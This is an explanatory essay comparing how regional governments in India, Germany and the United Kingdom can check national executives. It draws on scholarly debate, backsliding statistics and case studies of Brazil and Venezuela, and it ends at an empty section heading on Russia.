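# Regional governments as checks on national executives in India, Germany and the United Kingdom

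## How India, Germany and the UK divide power between centre and regions

A regional government is an elected government below the national one. In India it is a state, in Germany a Land (plural Länder), and in the United Kingdom the devolved government of Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. Each has its own voters, ministers and officials, so some public power lies outside the central executive, meaning the national head of government, the ministers and the agencies they direct. An old argument for this arrangement is that it makes it harder for one national leader to take over the whole country. Scholars disagree about whether that works. A newer question is whether regional governments would still obstruct a leader who could use AI systems for work that now takes the cooperation of thousands of people.

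One of the Nazi Party's first moves in power was to put the German states under central control, as Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak (2024) recount in *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*. In response, the drafters of West Germany's constitution after the Second World War barred any later amendment from changing the federal structure.

### Federation, devolution and democratic backsliding

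India and Germany are federations, which means their constitutions guarantee the regions certain powers that the centre cannot remove by ordinary law. The UK uses devolution, in which the national parliament grants powers to regions but keeps the legal right to take them back. *The Evolution of Devolution in the United Kingdom*, a paper from the Dublin think tank IIEA, adopts a definition under which a country that devolves power by ordinary statute remains a unitary state, because the centre can withdraw the powers at any time. Despite this legal right, withdrawing powers from a regional parliament that its voters want to keep could do the central government serious political damage.

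Democratic backsliding is the step-by-step weakening of elections, courts and other limits on power by an elected government. Most democracies that have become autocracies since the 1990s did so this way rather than through a coup, according to Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak. The leader wins a reasonably fair election, then extends control over the judges, the press and the bodies that run elections. Many of the steps are lawful, or arguably so, and few look like a seizure of power on their own. This makes it harder for a regional government to resist, because there may never be an obvious time to start.

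### India

India's constitution divides legislative subjects into three lists. Under Article 246 (published by India's Ministry of External Affairs in *Relations Between the Union and the States*), only the national Parliament can legislate on the Union List and, in normal times, only a state's legislature can legislate on the State List. Both can legislate on the Concurrent List. The Union List, set out in the *Seventh Schedule*, begins with defence and the armed forces and includes sending central forces into a state to support the civil authorities. *Enumeration of Legislative Powers in India* (2023), a report from the Prime Minister's economic advisory council (EAC-PM), explains that each government's executive power extends as far as its legislature's power to make law.

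The scheme leans towards the centre in most places where the two levels meet:

- Subjects that appear on neither the State List nor the Concurrent List belong to Parliament.
- When state and central laws on a concurrent subject conflict, the central law normally wins.
- Parliament can legislate on a State List subject for up to a year at a time, renewably, if two-thirds of those voting in the upper house declare this to be in the national interest. During a proclaimed national emergency it needs no such vote.
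- States must use their executive power so as to comply with central laws, and the centre may give them directions for that purpose.

Each Indian state has an elected assembly, a chief minister and other ministers who answer to the assembly, and a Governor. The President of India, who acts on the central cabinet's advice, appoints the Governor and can remove them at any time. Under the constitution's part on *The States*, the Governor appoints the chief minister and can dissolve the assembly. Governors ordinarily act on the advice of the state's ministers, but the constitution reserves some matters to their discretion, and its text gives the Governor the final decision on which matters those are. An appointee of the centre therefore has formal power over who governs a state. The centre can also suspend a state government and rule directly, which is known as President's Rule.

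India's constitution makes the powers of states in general much safer than the existence of any one state. *Amendment of the Constitution* requires any change to the three lists to win a majority of all members and two-thirds of those voting in each house of Parliament, and then to be ratified by at least half the state legislatures. Parliament can redraw, merge or shrink a state by ordinary law. *The Union and its Territory*, the constitution's opening part, requires that the state's legislature have a chance to give its views first, but Parliament does not have to follow them. In 2019 the government of Prime Minister Narendra Modi ended the statehood of Jammu and Kashmir, India's only Muslim-majority state, and turned it into a territory under central rule.

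Indian judges have added another limit, the "basic structure" doctrine. CourtBook's *Amendment of the Constitution* summarises it as barring Parliament from altering the constitution's fundamental framework, even with the required majorities.

### Germany

Germany has sixteen Länder, five of which date from reunification in 1990, according to the Forum of Federations. The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), in Legislationline's English text, gives the Länder all state power that it does not assign to the federation. The Länder have less legislative power than this suggests, because the lists of federal and shared subjects are long and cover most of civil, criminal, economic and labour law.

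The Länder have a larger role in carrying out federal laws than in making them. Under Article 83 they carry out these laws "in their own right", setting up the offices and usually deciding the procedures. In most fields, federal ministers therefore depend on officials whom the Land governments hire and direct. The federation has its own staff for some tasks, including the foreign service, the armed forces, the border police and federal finance. It also checks whether the Länder apply federal law correctly, and in certain fields it can give them instructions.

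The Länder also take part in making federal law through the Bundesrat, a federal chamber whose members are ministers of the Land governments. Each Land has between three and six votes, depending on population, and must cast them as a block. In India, state assemblies elect most members of the upper house, but state governments themselves have no vote there.

Amending Germany's Basic Law requires two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat. No amendment may abolish the division into Länder or the principle that the Länder take part in legislation. Their boundaries can change, but a federal law that creates a new Land or substantially redraws an old one needs a referendum in the Länder affected. Indian states have no comparable protections.

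### The United Kingdom

The UK Parliament set up devolved legislatures for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland at the end of the 1990s and gave them unequal powers. Forum of Federations' *Devolution Under the new Labour Government* (2025) attributes this to different motives for devolution. Scottish voters strongly supported self-government. Support was weaker in Wales, where the main concern was preserving language and culture. At first, only Scotland and Northern Ireland could pass primary legislation; Wales gained that power later. Education is devolved, so school policy now varies across the UK.

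England has no parliament or government of its own. It has local bodies with narrower powers, such as the Mayor of London and the Greater London Authority, but for most purposes UK ministers govern it directly. Well over four-fifths of the UK's people live in England, so any restraint the devolved governments exert does not cover most of the population.

Scottish devolution also has a different legal basis because it rests on an ordinary statute. The *Scotland Act 1998* preserves Westminster's power to make laws for Scotland, but provides that Westminster "will not normally" legislate on devolved matters without the Scottish Parliament's consent. A later addition to the Act, headed *Permanence of the Scottish Parliament and Scottish Government*, describes both institutions as permanent and rules out abolishing them without a referendum in Scotland. Under the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty,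 however, Westminster can repeal any statute, including these provisions.

### Five things a regional government can do

"Checking" a central executive covers several different activities, and a region may be well placed for one and helpless at another.

Regional governments can check a national executive by vetoing national laws. German Land governments have the clearest version of this power, which they exercise through the Bundesrat. A federal law that obliges the Länder to provide cash benefits or comparable services, partly at their own expense, needs the Bundesrat's consent to pass. Just over a third of the Bundesrat's votes can block a constitutional amendment. A veto only constrains a leader who needs a new law, so it cannot prevent the misuse of existing powers.

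A regional government can refuse to carry out a law. Indian states governed by opposition parties did this with the Citizenship Amendment Act of 2019, which eased the path to citizenship for non-Muslim migrants from three neighbouring countries, and with a planned national register of citizens. Their legal position was weak because states have a duty to comply with central laws. Such refusals have force because the centre needs the region's officials to do the work. If the centre can do it another way, I would expect a refusal to achieve little beyond publicity.

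A regional government can challenge the centre in court. The Scottish Government wanted a second independence referendum, but the UK Government would not agree to the kind of order that had authorised the one in 2014. Scotland's senior law officer asked the UK Supreme Court in 2022 whether the Scottish Parliament could legislate for a vote without that agreement. The judges held unanimously that it could not, as the law firm Harper Macleod reports in *Only Westminster has the power to authorise a second Scottish Independence referendum*. The case was more an attempt to extend regional power than a defence against central encroachment, but it shows that a region that goes to court depends on the law and the judges. German Länder are in a better position because any Land government can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to test a federal law against the constitution.

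The Land governments can delay a German bill even when it does not need the Bundesrat's consent. They have six weeks to comment on a government bill before the Bundestag considers it, or nine if they ask for more time. Once the bill has passed, they have three weeks to demand a joint mediation committee and, when that committee has finished, two more weeks to object. A majority of the Bundestag's members can override the objection. But if two-thirds of the Bundesrat's votes supported the objection, the Bundestag also needs a two-thirds majority to override it, which makes the objection nearly a veto.

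Finally, regional government can keep an opposition party in office. McHarg (2019) observes that while Labour governed in both London and Edinburgh, Scottish policy diverged only mildly from policy in the rest of the UK. It diverged more after 2007, when Scottish and UK election results began to differ and the Scottish National Party took office in Edinburgh. A party that has lost nationally but runs a region has a budget, a public platform and a record in government to show voters. The other four checks also depend on this one, because a regional government run by the national leader's allies will seldom want to use them.

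### Preventing a seizure of power and slowing one

Much of the disagreement about regional governments arises because some people are considering whether they can prevent a seizure of power, while others are considering whether they can slow one that may still succeed.

Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak first ask whether backsliding occurred at all, then measure its severity and speed separately. They use a liberal democracy index, running from 0 to 1, from V-Dem, a research project that rates countries with the help of expert judgments. The severity of an episode is the country's score just before it began minus its lowest score during it, and the speed is the severity divided by the length of the episode in years. They also record whether the country ended up as an autocracy.

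Suppose a country falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The severity is 0.3 however long the fall takes, but the speed is 0.1 a year over three years and 0.03 a year over ten. Regional governments that slowed the fall from three years to ten would not have reduced its severity. But they would have delayed the full decline by seven years, which in most countries allows at least one more national election at which voters could remove the leader.

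The value of those years depends on what happens during them. If elections stay competitive and courts keep working, delay may be most of what a democracy needs. But a leader can also use the time to fill judicial vacancies as they come up or to win the regional governments one after another. The same paper concludes that India's opposition-run states have "certainly slowed" Modi's agenda but could not decisively block it. Whether that counts as a partial success or a failure depends on whether regional governments are expected to slow a national executive or to stop it.

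How long a region can keep checking the national executive depends partly on how easily the centre can change the rules that divide power, and this varies widely across the three countries.

| Country | Source of regional powers | Can the centre remove them? | By what majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | The constitution and its three lists | Not alone, for the lists. Parliament alone can redraw, merge or shrink a state. | Lists: a majority of all members and two-thirds of those voting in each house, plus half the state legislatures. A state's territory: a simple majority. |
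| Germany | The Basic Law | Particular powers, with the Bundesrat's agreement. Never the division into Länder or their participation in principle in legislation. | Two-thirds of the Bundestag's members and two-thirds of the Bundesrat's votes |
| United Kingdom | Acts of the UK Parliament | Yes, in law. For Scotland, statute calls for a referendum before abolition, but Parliament can repeal that statute. | A simple majority at Westminster |

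## Three views on whether regional governments restrain a national leader

Legal protection for regional powers helps only if regional governments use those powers against a leader who oversteps, and if using them works. Scholars disagree about how often it works. Some expect regional governments to slow almost any attempt to take over a country. Others expect this only where the regions are strong and enough of them are outside the leader's control. The most pessimistic think that an authoritarian central government will usually overcome the regions' resistance over time. Most of this literature is about the United States, so some of its assumptions don't hold in India, Germany or the UK.

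### Regional governments as a brake

James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, made the classic argument that state governments can check a national one. In *The Federalist* No. 51, an essay in favour of ratifying the Constitution, he argued that dividing power twice would give citizens "a double security", because the branches of the national government would check one another and so would the national and state governments. His argument leaves open which state powers would help restrain an elected leader who moves in small and mostly lawful steps.

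Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman (2020), in *Federalism for the Worst Case*, answer that what matters most is who employs the staff. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Leaders who dismantle a democracy from within usually do it by taking over the people who run its courts, police and elections. In Russia, the president came to appoint regional governors and could replace them for "loss of trust".
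2. A US president with a friendly Congress could lawfully take over much of the federal government.
3. Most American judges, police officers, prosecutors and election officials work for state or local governments.
4. The federal government cannot appoint or dismiss these people. Under what US lawyers call the anti-commandeering doctrine, it cannot conscript them into federal service either. Both protections appear to hold even in an emergency.
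5. A president would therefore have to win over or push aside officials in many states with different interests, or pay an enormous amount to duplicate them.
6. This takes time, and in that time the opposition may regroup or the president may lose an election.

US federal judges may be less secure than they look on paper, which supports the second step. Landau and colleagues cite President Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan to add a Supreme Court seat for each of six justices older than seventy and a half, which would have enlarged the court from nine to fifteen. Most scholars who have studied the plan think it would have been constitutional. It failed because the Senate rejected it, even though Roosevelt's party had a large majority there. Federal civil servants are less secure than judges because their job protections rest mainly on statutes and executive orders. A president can move them to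 distant or powerless posts even without new legislation.

The fourth step distinguishes this argument from the economist Tyler Cowen's simpler one, that the US federal bureaucracy is too large and unwieldy for any leader to steer towards authoritarianism. Landau and colleagues think Cowen underrates a president's power over federal employees. They argue that a small state agency may be a better obstacle than a huge federal one, because no federal official can fire the state agency's head.

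They claim only that large, independent state bureaucracies can delay a president. They think a determined president with support in Congress would probably succeed in the end. They accept that such bureaucracies are cumbersome in ordinary times, and they do not recommend that other countries copy the American system wholesale.

It would be hard to copy in any case, because the fourth step describes an unusual feature of US law. Indian states and the UK's devolved governments have much weaker protection from central government. Germany's Länder come closer to the American model because they hire their own officials, although those officials must sometimes follow federal instructions.

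A second version of the brake argument relies more on elections than on officials. The law professors Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq gave federalism only a few pages in a book on saving constitutional democracy, on the grounds that it can both help and harm democracy. Choudhry (2019) replied in a review of that book, *How to Save a Constitutional Democracy*, that they had dismissed federalism too quickly. A party that has lost nationally but governs a region can use it to train politicians and gain campaign experience for the next national election. Its control of the region also deprives the national ruling party of jobs and favours to hand out there.

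His examples are India, Mexico and Malaysia. India's Congress Party, which had dominated national politics since independence, lost power in eight states in 1967 and lost national elections in 1977, 1989 and 1996. In Mexico, the National Action Party won several governorships from 1992 and the presidency in 2000. In Malaysia, opposition parties won five states in 2008 and national power in 2018.

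In each case the opposition took eight to ten years to go from regional victories to a national one. Regional governments can therefore help remove a leader this way only if national elections stay competitive for about a decade, and a leader who moves quickly may end that competition sooner. Regional victories can also be a poor guide to national results. In March 2019, Choudhry took the Congress Party's recent wins in three northern Indian states as a sign that federalism was again increasing competition. Two months later, Modi's party won the national election with a larger majority than before.

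### A brake that needs strong regions outside the leader's control

In *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak argue that regional governments can restrain a national leader, but only when two demanding conditions are met at once.

To restrain a national leader, regions must have enough power to obstruct one. The most important powers are those over courts, police, elections, public services and money. No single power is decisive, but the more of them a region has, the harder it is for a leader to govern without its cooperation. This argument draws on the political scientist Jenna Bednar's distinction between robust and fragile federations. A federation is not robust when its regional governments lack the resources for "meaningful independence" from the centre, and a formal division of powers will not then stop an autocrat. For example,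 a region that legally controls its police but depends on the centre to pay them may have little control in practice.

The second condition is that the leader's opponents control a substantial number of regions. Madison wrote before modern political parties existed, so he could assume that a state government would defend its own powers. A governor who owes their career to the national leader has good reason not to defend them. Regions run by independent-minded members of the leader's own party can also count, but Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak expect fewer such members as politics becomes more polarised and voters come to care mainly about keeping the other party out.

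Neither condition restrains a leader much without the other. Powerful regions run by the leader's allies add to the leader's power, and the leader can mostly ignore protests from weak regions run by the opposition. On this view, a simple comparison of federations with other democracies should show little, and the paper indeed found no statistically significant link between federalism and backsliding. Bednar had warned that federations differ too much from one another for a yes-or-no variable to predict anything.

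This position is more plausible than an unconditional claim in either direction, but it is also harder to test. It holds that the number of independent regions a country needs depends on its rules for elections and lawmaking. That is surely right, but whenever a leader defeats several opposition-run regions, a defender of the theory can reply that there were too few of them. The prediction is most precise where the law sets a number, as with the third of Bundesrat votes that can block an amendment to Germany's constitution.

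Another worry is that a leader popular enough to threaten a democracy is likely to win regional elections too, so the second condition tends to fail when a country most needs it. Holding regional elections in different years from national ones may help a little, because voters who have tired of the leader can show it sooner.

### Little protection in the long run

*Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?*, by the legal scholar James Gardner (2026), makes the most developed case against relying on regional governments. Gardner argues that theory gives no basis for predicting what an authoritarian turn at the centre will do to democracy in the regions, though it does suggest that conflict will escalate when the two levels disagree about basic political commitments. The evidence he reviews fits this, since regional governments often resist and authoritarian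 central governments tend to punish and suppress the resistance. He thinks the most likely result, in both federations and unitary states, is competitive authoritarianism, in which elections continue but the ruling party tilts them in its favour.

Gardner explains the mechanism in more detail in an essay for Eurac Research, *Can federalism protect subnational units from national authoritarianism?* A region's ability to resist depends on how it can influence national decisions. In a democracy, its channels include a second chamber, as in Germany, formal consultation, as in Switzerland, and contacts within political parties, as in the United States. All of these require a central government that tolerates opposition. An authoritarian government will leave the regions without an independent national court in which to sue, an effective opposition party to work through or a free press to publicise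 their case. The regions can still withhold cooperation, defy orders or try to secede, but these methods become much riskier when little restrains the central government from using violence.

The centre may also find help inside the region. Gardner compares Republicans in Democratic-run US states to the local elites whom ancient empires won over with privileges. Both are minorities who believe they deserve more than they have, and he thinks they may trade away their region's autonomy to get it. His chapter *Democratic Backsliding in Federal States* (2025) adds that a party closely integrated across the national and regional levels can spread authoritarian methods as well as prevent resistance to them, since Republican control of a US state is strongly associated with common backsliding tactics in that state's government.

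The Persian, Roman and Ottoman empires seem to be counterexamples, because they allowed a good deal of local self-government. In *Federalism and the Limits of Subnational Political Heterogeneity*, Gardner replies that they allowed it only in matters the rulers did not care about (Gardner (2021) draws on the same comparison). After the Macedonians conquered Athens, they let its democratic institutions continue without real power, and they abolished even those after a revolt. Modern states generally tolerate less internal variety than the old empires did. A leader who mainly wanted money might therefore leave the regions alone, while one with an ideological programme probably would not. Gardner expects democratic regions under such a government to suffer the same "slow strangulation" he sees in Hong Kong.

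However, Hong Kong and the ancient empires are weak evidence about the earlier stages of a takeover, because their central governments were already autocratic. China's leaders did not have to win a competitive national election while they tightened control over Hong Kong, so its fate shows little about whether regions can obstruct a leader who does. Landau and colleagues are mostly concerned with those earlier stages. Both sides may well be right. Regional governments could delay a takeover for a few years but then succumb if the national opposition fails to use that time.

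Gardner's article is also more cautious than his essay, though still pessimistic. In the essay he calls lasting resistance by states such as California or New York "virtually impossible" under a decisively authoritarian US government. In the article he concludes that federalism "may offer little meaningful protection" over the long term, but he allows that resistance could succeed in particular cases and asks for more research. The article is the better guide to the strength of the case because it is later and draws on more evidence about modern governments.

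### Regions that shelter local autocrats

Some scholars object instead that regional power can itself threaten democracy. In 1964 the political scientist William Riker wrote that anyone who disapproved of racism in the United States should disapprove of federalism. He was referring to the southern states, which had used their control of elections and policing to deny Black citizens the vote and other basic rights. Control of elections and policing is among the powers that Landau and colleagues want to keep from a president, and they acknowledge this danger.

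Edward Gibson, another political scientist, has studied what he calls authoritarian enclaves, meaning regions under autocratic rule inside a democratic country. His cases include Argentina, Mexico and the United States. Some enclaves last a long time. Those in the American South ended only when the federal government intervened, according to work by Robert Mickey that Choudhry cites. Other researchers argue that enclaves can spread authoritarian rule to the national level, in which case a strong region may help create the danger it is supposed to guard against.

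Bednar observes that the same regional strength that can damage democracy within a region may protect democracy against a national autocrat. The danger within regions is therefore not necessarily a reason to keep them weak. There is no obvious way to give regions a power that only democrats can use, so how much power they should have depends partly on whether the greater danger in a country comes from the centre or the regions, which can change within a generation.

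Gardner thinks democratic regions are unlikely to survive under an autocracy, even though Gibson found that autocratic regions can survive for decades in a democracy. A democratic government that wants to reform an autocratic region has to work through courts and a legislature in which that region has allies. An autocratic government faces fewer such limits.

### Why regions that want to resist may give way

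Even strong regions with opposition governments may fail to act, because each is better off resisting only if others do too. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) analyses limits on rulers by treating the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. The same reasoning applies to regional governments.

Suppose a country has two regions, East and West, and the central executive tries to take over the police in both. Each region decides whether to resist without knowing what the other will do. The takeover fails only if both resist. A region's payoff is 10 if it keeps control of its police and 3 if it loses control. Resisting subtracts 2 whether or not it works, to account for legal fees, lost grants and political risk. These numbers are illustrative. In the table, East's payoff comes first.

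| | West resists | West gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **East resists** | 8, 8 | 1, 3 |
| **East gives way** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both regions resist, each keeps its police but loses 2 by resisting, which leaves 10 − 2 = 8. If East resists alone, it loses its police as well as the 2, which leaves 3 − 2 = 1. The outcomes where both resist and where both give way are stable, because a region that switched alone would do worse. Both regions prefer 8 to 3, but they can still end up both giving way and getting 3 each.

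East's choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to West resisting. East gets an average of 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 7*p*, if it resists, and 3 for certain if it gives way. It should therefore resist if *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%.

The central executive can raise this threshold by punishing a region that resists alone. If the punishment takes a further 5 from the lone resister, leaving it with −4, East should resist only if *p* is above 7/12, or about 58%. The threat alone may deter a region, and punishing one region can discourage the others. This is one reason to take seriously Gardner's finding that authoritarian governments tend to punish regional resistance, even if they do so only occasionally.

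The executive does better still by taking on one region at a time. Suppose it goes after East's police and leaves West alone. West now gets 10 if it stays out and 8 if it helps East, so it stays out. East expects this and gives way. The executive can later turn to West, which no longer has a strong neighbour to help it. A far-sighted West might see this coming. If helping East would defeat the executive for good, West should give up 2 to do so whenever it thinks the chance of being next, and so losing 7, is above 2/7. But regional politicians who face an election next year may not think that far ahead, and the executive has an incentive to assure them that East is a special case.

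Party alignment makes coordination harder. If the leader's allies govern West, they may welcome the takeover, and it would then make no sense for East to resist, because it would be resisting alone. In larger federations, neither the leader nor the opposition needs every region's cooperation, but each region still has to guess whether enough others will resist. Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak likewise warn that opposition parties may have serious trouble coordinating.

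The executive must also decide whether to attempt a takeover. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 5 to it, a failed one is worth −4, and not trying is worth 0. It should then try if it thinks the chance that the regions will resist together is below 5/9, or about 56%. Above that, it does better to leave them alone. Weingast calls this kind of limit self-enforcing, because respecting it is in the ruler's own interest. This makes the historical record harder to interpret, because a country where no region has ever had to resist might have a very effective check, or might never have had a leader who wanted to test it.

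Clear constitutional rules can help regions coordinate, because breaking one gives every region the same signal that the centre has gone too far. Cancelling an election sends that signal, but a series of lawful changes to police funding does not, because regions may disagree about which change goes too far. Choudhry thinks constitutional "speed bumps" are useful partly for this reason, since a delay gives opponents a particular event around which to mobilise the public.

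Making the regions as strong as possible would cause other problems, because regions strong enough to ignore the centre could also refuse to contribute to what they all need. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, de Figueiredo and Weingast (2005) start from a difficulty that Riker had identified. The centre needs enough power to provide things like defence and to make the regions do their share, but not so much that it can absorb all public authority. They conclude that a federation lasts only if both levels have an incentive to keep to the arrangement.

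Rocco and Nolette (2026), in *Making Federalism Work (for Democracy)*, put more weight on what regional politicians choose to do. They agree with the pessimists that the formal structure of American federalism does little to constrain an authoritarian president. But they argue that federalism gives state and local officials legal, financial and organisational resources, which they can use to make authoritarian measures harder and dissent easier. In the two-region example, lowering the cost of resistance from 2 to 1 would halve the threshold for *p*, from 2/7 to 1/7, but would not help a region whose neighbour was certain to give way.

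### Four disputed points

The central executive's power to remove a regional government may matter more than anything else, because a dismissed government can no longer veto, sue or refuse to cooperate. Landau and colleagues can assume that a US president has no such power. India's central government does have it, so the argument that regions restrain a national leader depends there on whether judges and political consequences keep the centre from using it freely. If they do not, the regions' other powers are much weaker than they appear.

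It is also unclear how long regions stay outside the leader's control. Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak's argument holds only if a substantial number remain outside it throughout the period of danger. The pessimists' view would be stronger if leaders usually won the regions over one by one, or if regional governments run by the leader's party almost never objected. Cases in which such governments did object would count against that view.

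Even where police, officials and election staff legally answer to a regional minister, they may hesitate to follow that minister in a serious conflict if the centre controls their budget or the careers of their senior officers. Landau and colleagues' argument is strongest where regional governments control hiring, pay and dismissal as well as day-to-day orders.

The newest dispute is about whether a national leader will still need regional government staff. Landau and colleagues' argument relies on state governments' work being enormously expensive to duplicate. If AI systems could do enough of that work cheaply, the staff's refusal to cooperate might no longer delay anything, even if the regional government kept full control of them.

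## What the record of federal democracies shows

Since 1974 federal democracies have backslid about as often as unitary ones. This is the main statistical finding of *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, which compares all the world's democracies over nearly fifty years. But only four federal democracies backslid in that time, too few to show much about whether federalism makes backsliding more or less likely. The histories of particular countries are more informative, though they are easier to fit to a theory after the fact.

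### Counting democracies and backsliders

Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak start with the 105 democracies, 18 of them federal, that scored at least 0.5 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index for eight or more consecutive years between 1974 and 2021. This index covers free and competitive elections and the freedoms they depend on. To detect backsliding, they use V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which also covers courts and other limits on the executive, because elected leaders can weaken those limits without interfering with elections.

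Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak then narrow the list in two steps, which they explain in their *Appendix*. First, they keep the 52 countries whose V-Dem score fell so far below its earlier peak that the published margins of error for the two scores no longer overlapped. Next, they keep only those whose decline also appears in at least two other sources, such as Freedom House's ratings, and remove cases like Thailand, where a coup ended democracy. This leaves 21 backsliders.

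| | Federal democracies | Unitary democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the dataset | 18 | 87 |
| Backslid | 4 (22%) | 17 (20%) |
| Average severity (points on the 0–1 index) | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Average speed (points a year) | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Backsliders that became autocracies | 2 of 4 (50%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Speed matters most to the argument that regional governments slow a decline, and the average decline was faster in federal democracies. A gap of that size would appear by chance about 18% of the time if federalism made no difference, so it is weak evidence that federalism does harm, but it doesn't support the claim that federalism slows declines. The gap in severity comes mostly from Venezuela. Without Venezuela, the federal average falls to 0.20, close to the unitary one.

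The second step changes the direction of the result. Among the 52 countries that passed the first step, six were federal and 46 unitary, which is 33% of federal democracies and 53% of unitary ones. That gap favours federalism, though it isn't statistically significant either. There is good reason to prefer the shorter list, since it doesn't depend on one organisation's ratings, but the finding isn't firm because a reasonable change in method reverses its direction.

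### Why four cases cannot settle the matter

Even if federalism gave complete protection against the final fall into autocracy, the test would not have found a significant difference. In that case, none of the four federal backsliders would have fallen, while nine of the 17 unitary ones did. If those nine falls were scattered at random among the 21 backsliders, the chance that all four federal countries would escape is 12/21 × 11/20 × 10/19 × 9/18, or about 8%. Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they call a difference significant.

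The backsliding rate for federal democracies is almost as uncertain. It is 22% (four out of 18), with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 48%. The data are therefore consistent with federalism cutting the risk by more than half or doubling it.

The sample also leaves out some of the most relevant countries. Russia, Pakistan, Malaysia and Ethiopia are federations, but none scored 0.5 for eight years in a row. A federation whose national government subdues the regions before democracy is well established can't enter the dataset, so the dataset may miss some of federalism's worst failures. Fourteen federal democracies, including Germany, never backslid. Regional governments may have deterred potential autocrats there, or there may have been no potential autocrats.

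Because a yes-or-no label for federalism is crude, Kaufman and colleagues also used the Regional Authority Index, which rates the power of regions in 96 countries on a scale from 0 to 30. One component, self-rule, measures a regional government's authority over its own territory on a scale from 0 to 18. They averaged each country's score over several years and estimated whether it predicted backsliding in a given year. They repeated the analysis for the overall index and for self-rule, using the list of 52 and the list of 21, for periods starting in 1974 and in 2006.

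Six of the eight tests showed no significant relationship between decentralisation and backsliding. In the other two, which used self-rule and the shorter list, countries with more regional self-rule were more likely to backslide. The main article reports only the lack of a significant relationship, which fairly summarises most of the tests but omits the result of these two.

This evidence is weak. The tests don't control for wealth, ethnic division or the age of the democracy, and Kaufman and colleagues call them "at best illustrative". Large and divided countries may give their regions more self-rule and also be harder to keep democratic. More importantly, none of the eight tests accounts for who governed the regions, so they can't show whether strong regions help only when the leader's opponents run them.

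The case histories of the four federal backsliders, the United States, Brazil, Venezuela and India, do look at who governed. Before the decline began, V-Dem's ratings of electoral bodies and courts were fairly similar in the United States, Brazil and India and somewhat lower in Venezuela, so large differences in national institutions probably don't explain the different outcomes. However, the two countries that stayed democratic had both strong regions and many regional governments outside the leader's control, while the two that Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak class as autocracies were weaker on both, so it is hard to tell which condition mattered more. The scholars also knew how each case had ended when they judged whether the conditions held.

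### Brazil

Brazil is the best evidence outside the United States that regional governments can help contain a national leader. Jair Bolsonaro, who became president in January 2019, threatened to ignore Supreme Court rulings and warned of fraud well before the 2022 election. The states he faced raise and spend more than those of any other Latin American federation. Their governors have wide authority over schools and health care and command the military police, which despite the name are state forces responsible for public order.

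After Brazil's 2018 elections, 13 of the 27 governors sided with Bolsonaro, eight opposed him and six did neither. His support soon shrank. João Doria, the governor of São Paulo, had campaigned as an ally but by 2021 was a likely rival for the presidency. Wilson Witzel in Rio de Janeiro broke with him over the Covid-19 pandemic, and most governors imposed restrictions that he opposed. Counts of party alignment at the time of an election can therefore overstate a leader's control, at least where governors have their own voters and ambitions and the president has no disciplined party.

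The police were a greater worry. Some officers joined rallies for Bolsonaro even though the law forbade it. In 2021, 25 of the 27 governors issued a joint statement promising to keep the state police within constitutional limits. Few police took part in the protests that followed Bolsonaro's narrow defeat in October 2022. The governors' pledge may have helped, but its effect is hard to judge because nobody ordered the police to help overturn the result.

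A national electoral court, not the states, ran Brazil's election. The president appoints two of the court's seven members from names the Supreme Court puts forward. To capture the court, Bolsonaro would have needed a disciplined majority in Congress, and his first coalition there had eleven parties. Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak attribute this obstacle partly to federalism, because many of Brazil's parties depend on state and local political machines. That seems right but incomplete, because Brazil's rules for electing Congress also encourage small parties, and a unitary country could adopt the same rules.

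After the vote, national institutions did the most to protect the result directly. The courts quickly confirmed it, and the armed forces declined to challenge it. Regional control of policing also had a drawback. When a mob stormed government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023, questions arose about whether the governor of the Federal District had been complicit. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge who also headed the electoral court, suspended him for 90 days. The governor later joined the other governors in condemning the violence.

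### Venezuela

Venezuela's opposition governors had few means to resist the national executive. The president appointed all governors until 1989, when voters began to elect them. By 1998, when Hugo Chávez won the presidency, regional parties held 10 of the 23 governorships. His opponents won nine of 23 states (39%) in the 2000 regional elections, according to Kaufman and colleagues. In Brazil, a smaller share of governors (30%) initially opposed Bolsonaro openly. The comparison isn't exact, because some of Brazil's other governors were also independent, but it suggests that Chávez's success did not depend on controlling nearly every region from the start.

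Venezuela's states depended on the national government for almost all their money. As oil income rose, Chávez sent more of it through social programmes and local councils that the national government controlled. The courts and election administration were also national. Chávez's supporters in the legislature enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the electoral council with loyalists. The electoral council disqualified more than 300 opposition candidates before the 2008 regional elections.

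Venezuela's states had some police, and in the early 2000s opposition governors used them to protect marches against Chávez. But the state police were no match for the National Guard, which had about 33,000 officers. Chávez later purged the army and created a militia as a further counterweight.

Regional office produced challengers in Venezuela. The main opposition candidate in every presidential election from 1998 to 2013 was a current or former governor, much as Choudhry's argument about India, Mexico and Malaysia would predict. Weak federalism is only part of the reason they all lost. The oil boom made Chávez popular, and the opposition was divided and still associated with a discredited older party system. The national government could also punish a challenger. Manuel Rosales, a governor who ran in 2006, went into exile in 2009 when national prosecutors charged him with corruption.

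Venezuela's governors also struggled to act together. They formed an association to defend their states, but differences in oil wealth and industry made it hard to agree. The opposition held only two states after 2004, and by the time it recovered to five in 2008, Chávez already controlled the courts, the electoral council and the army.

### Russia

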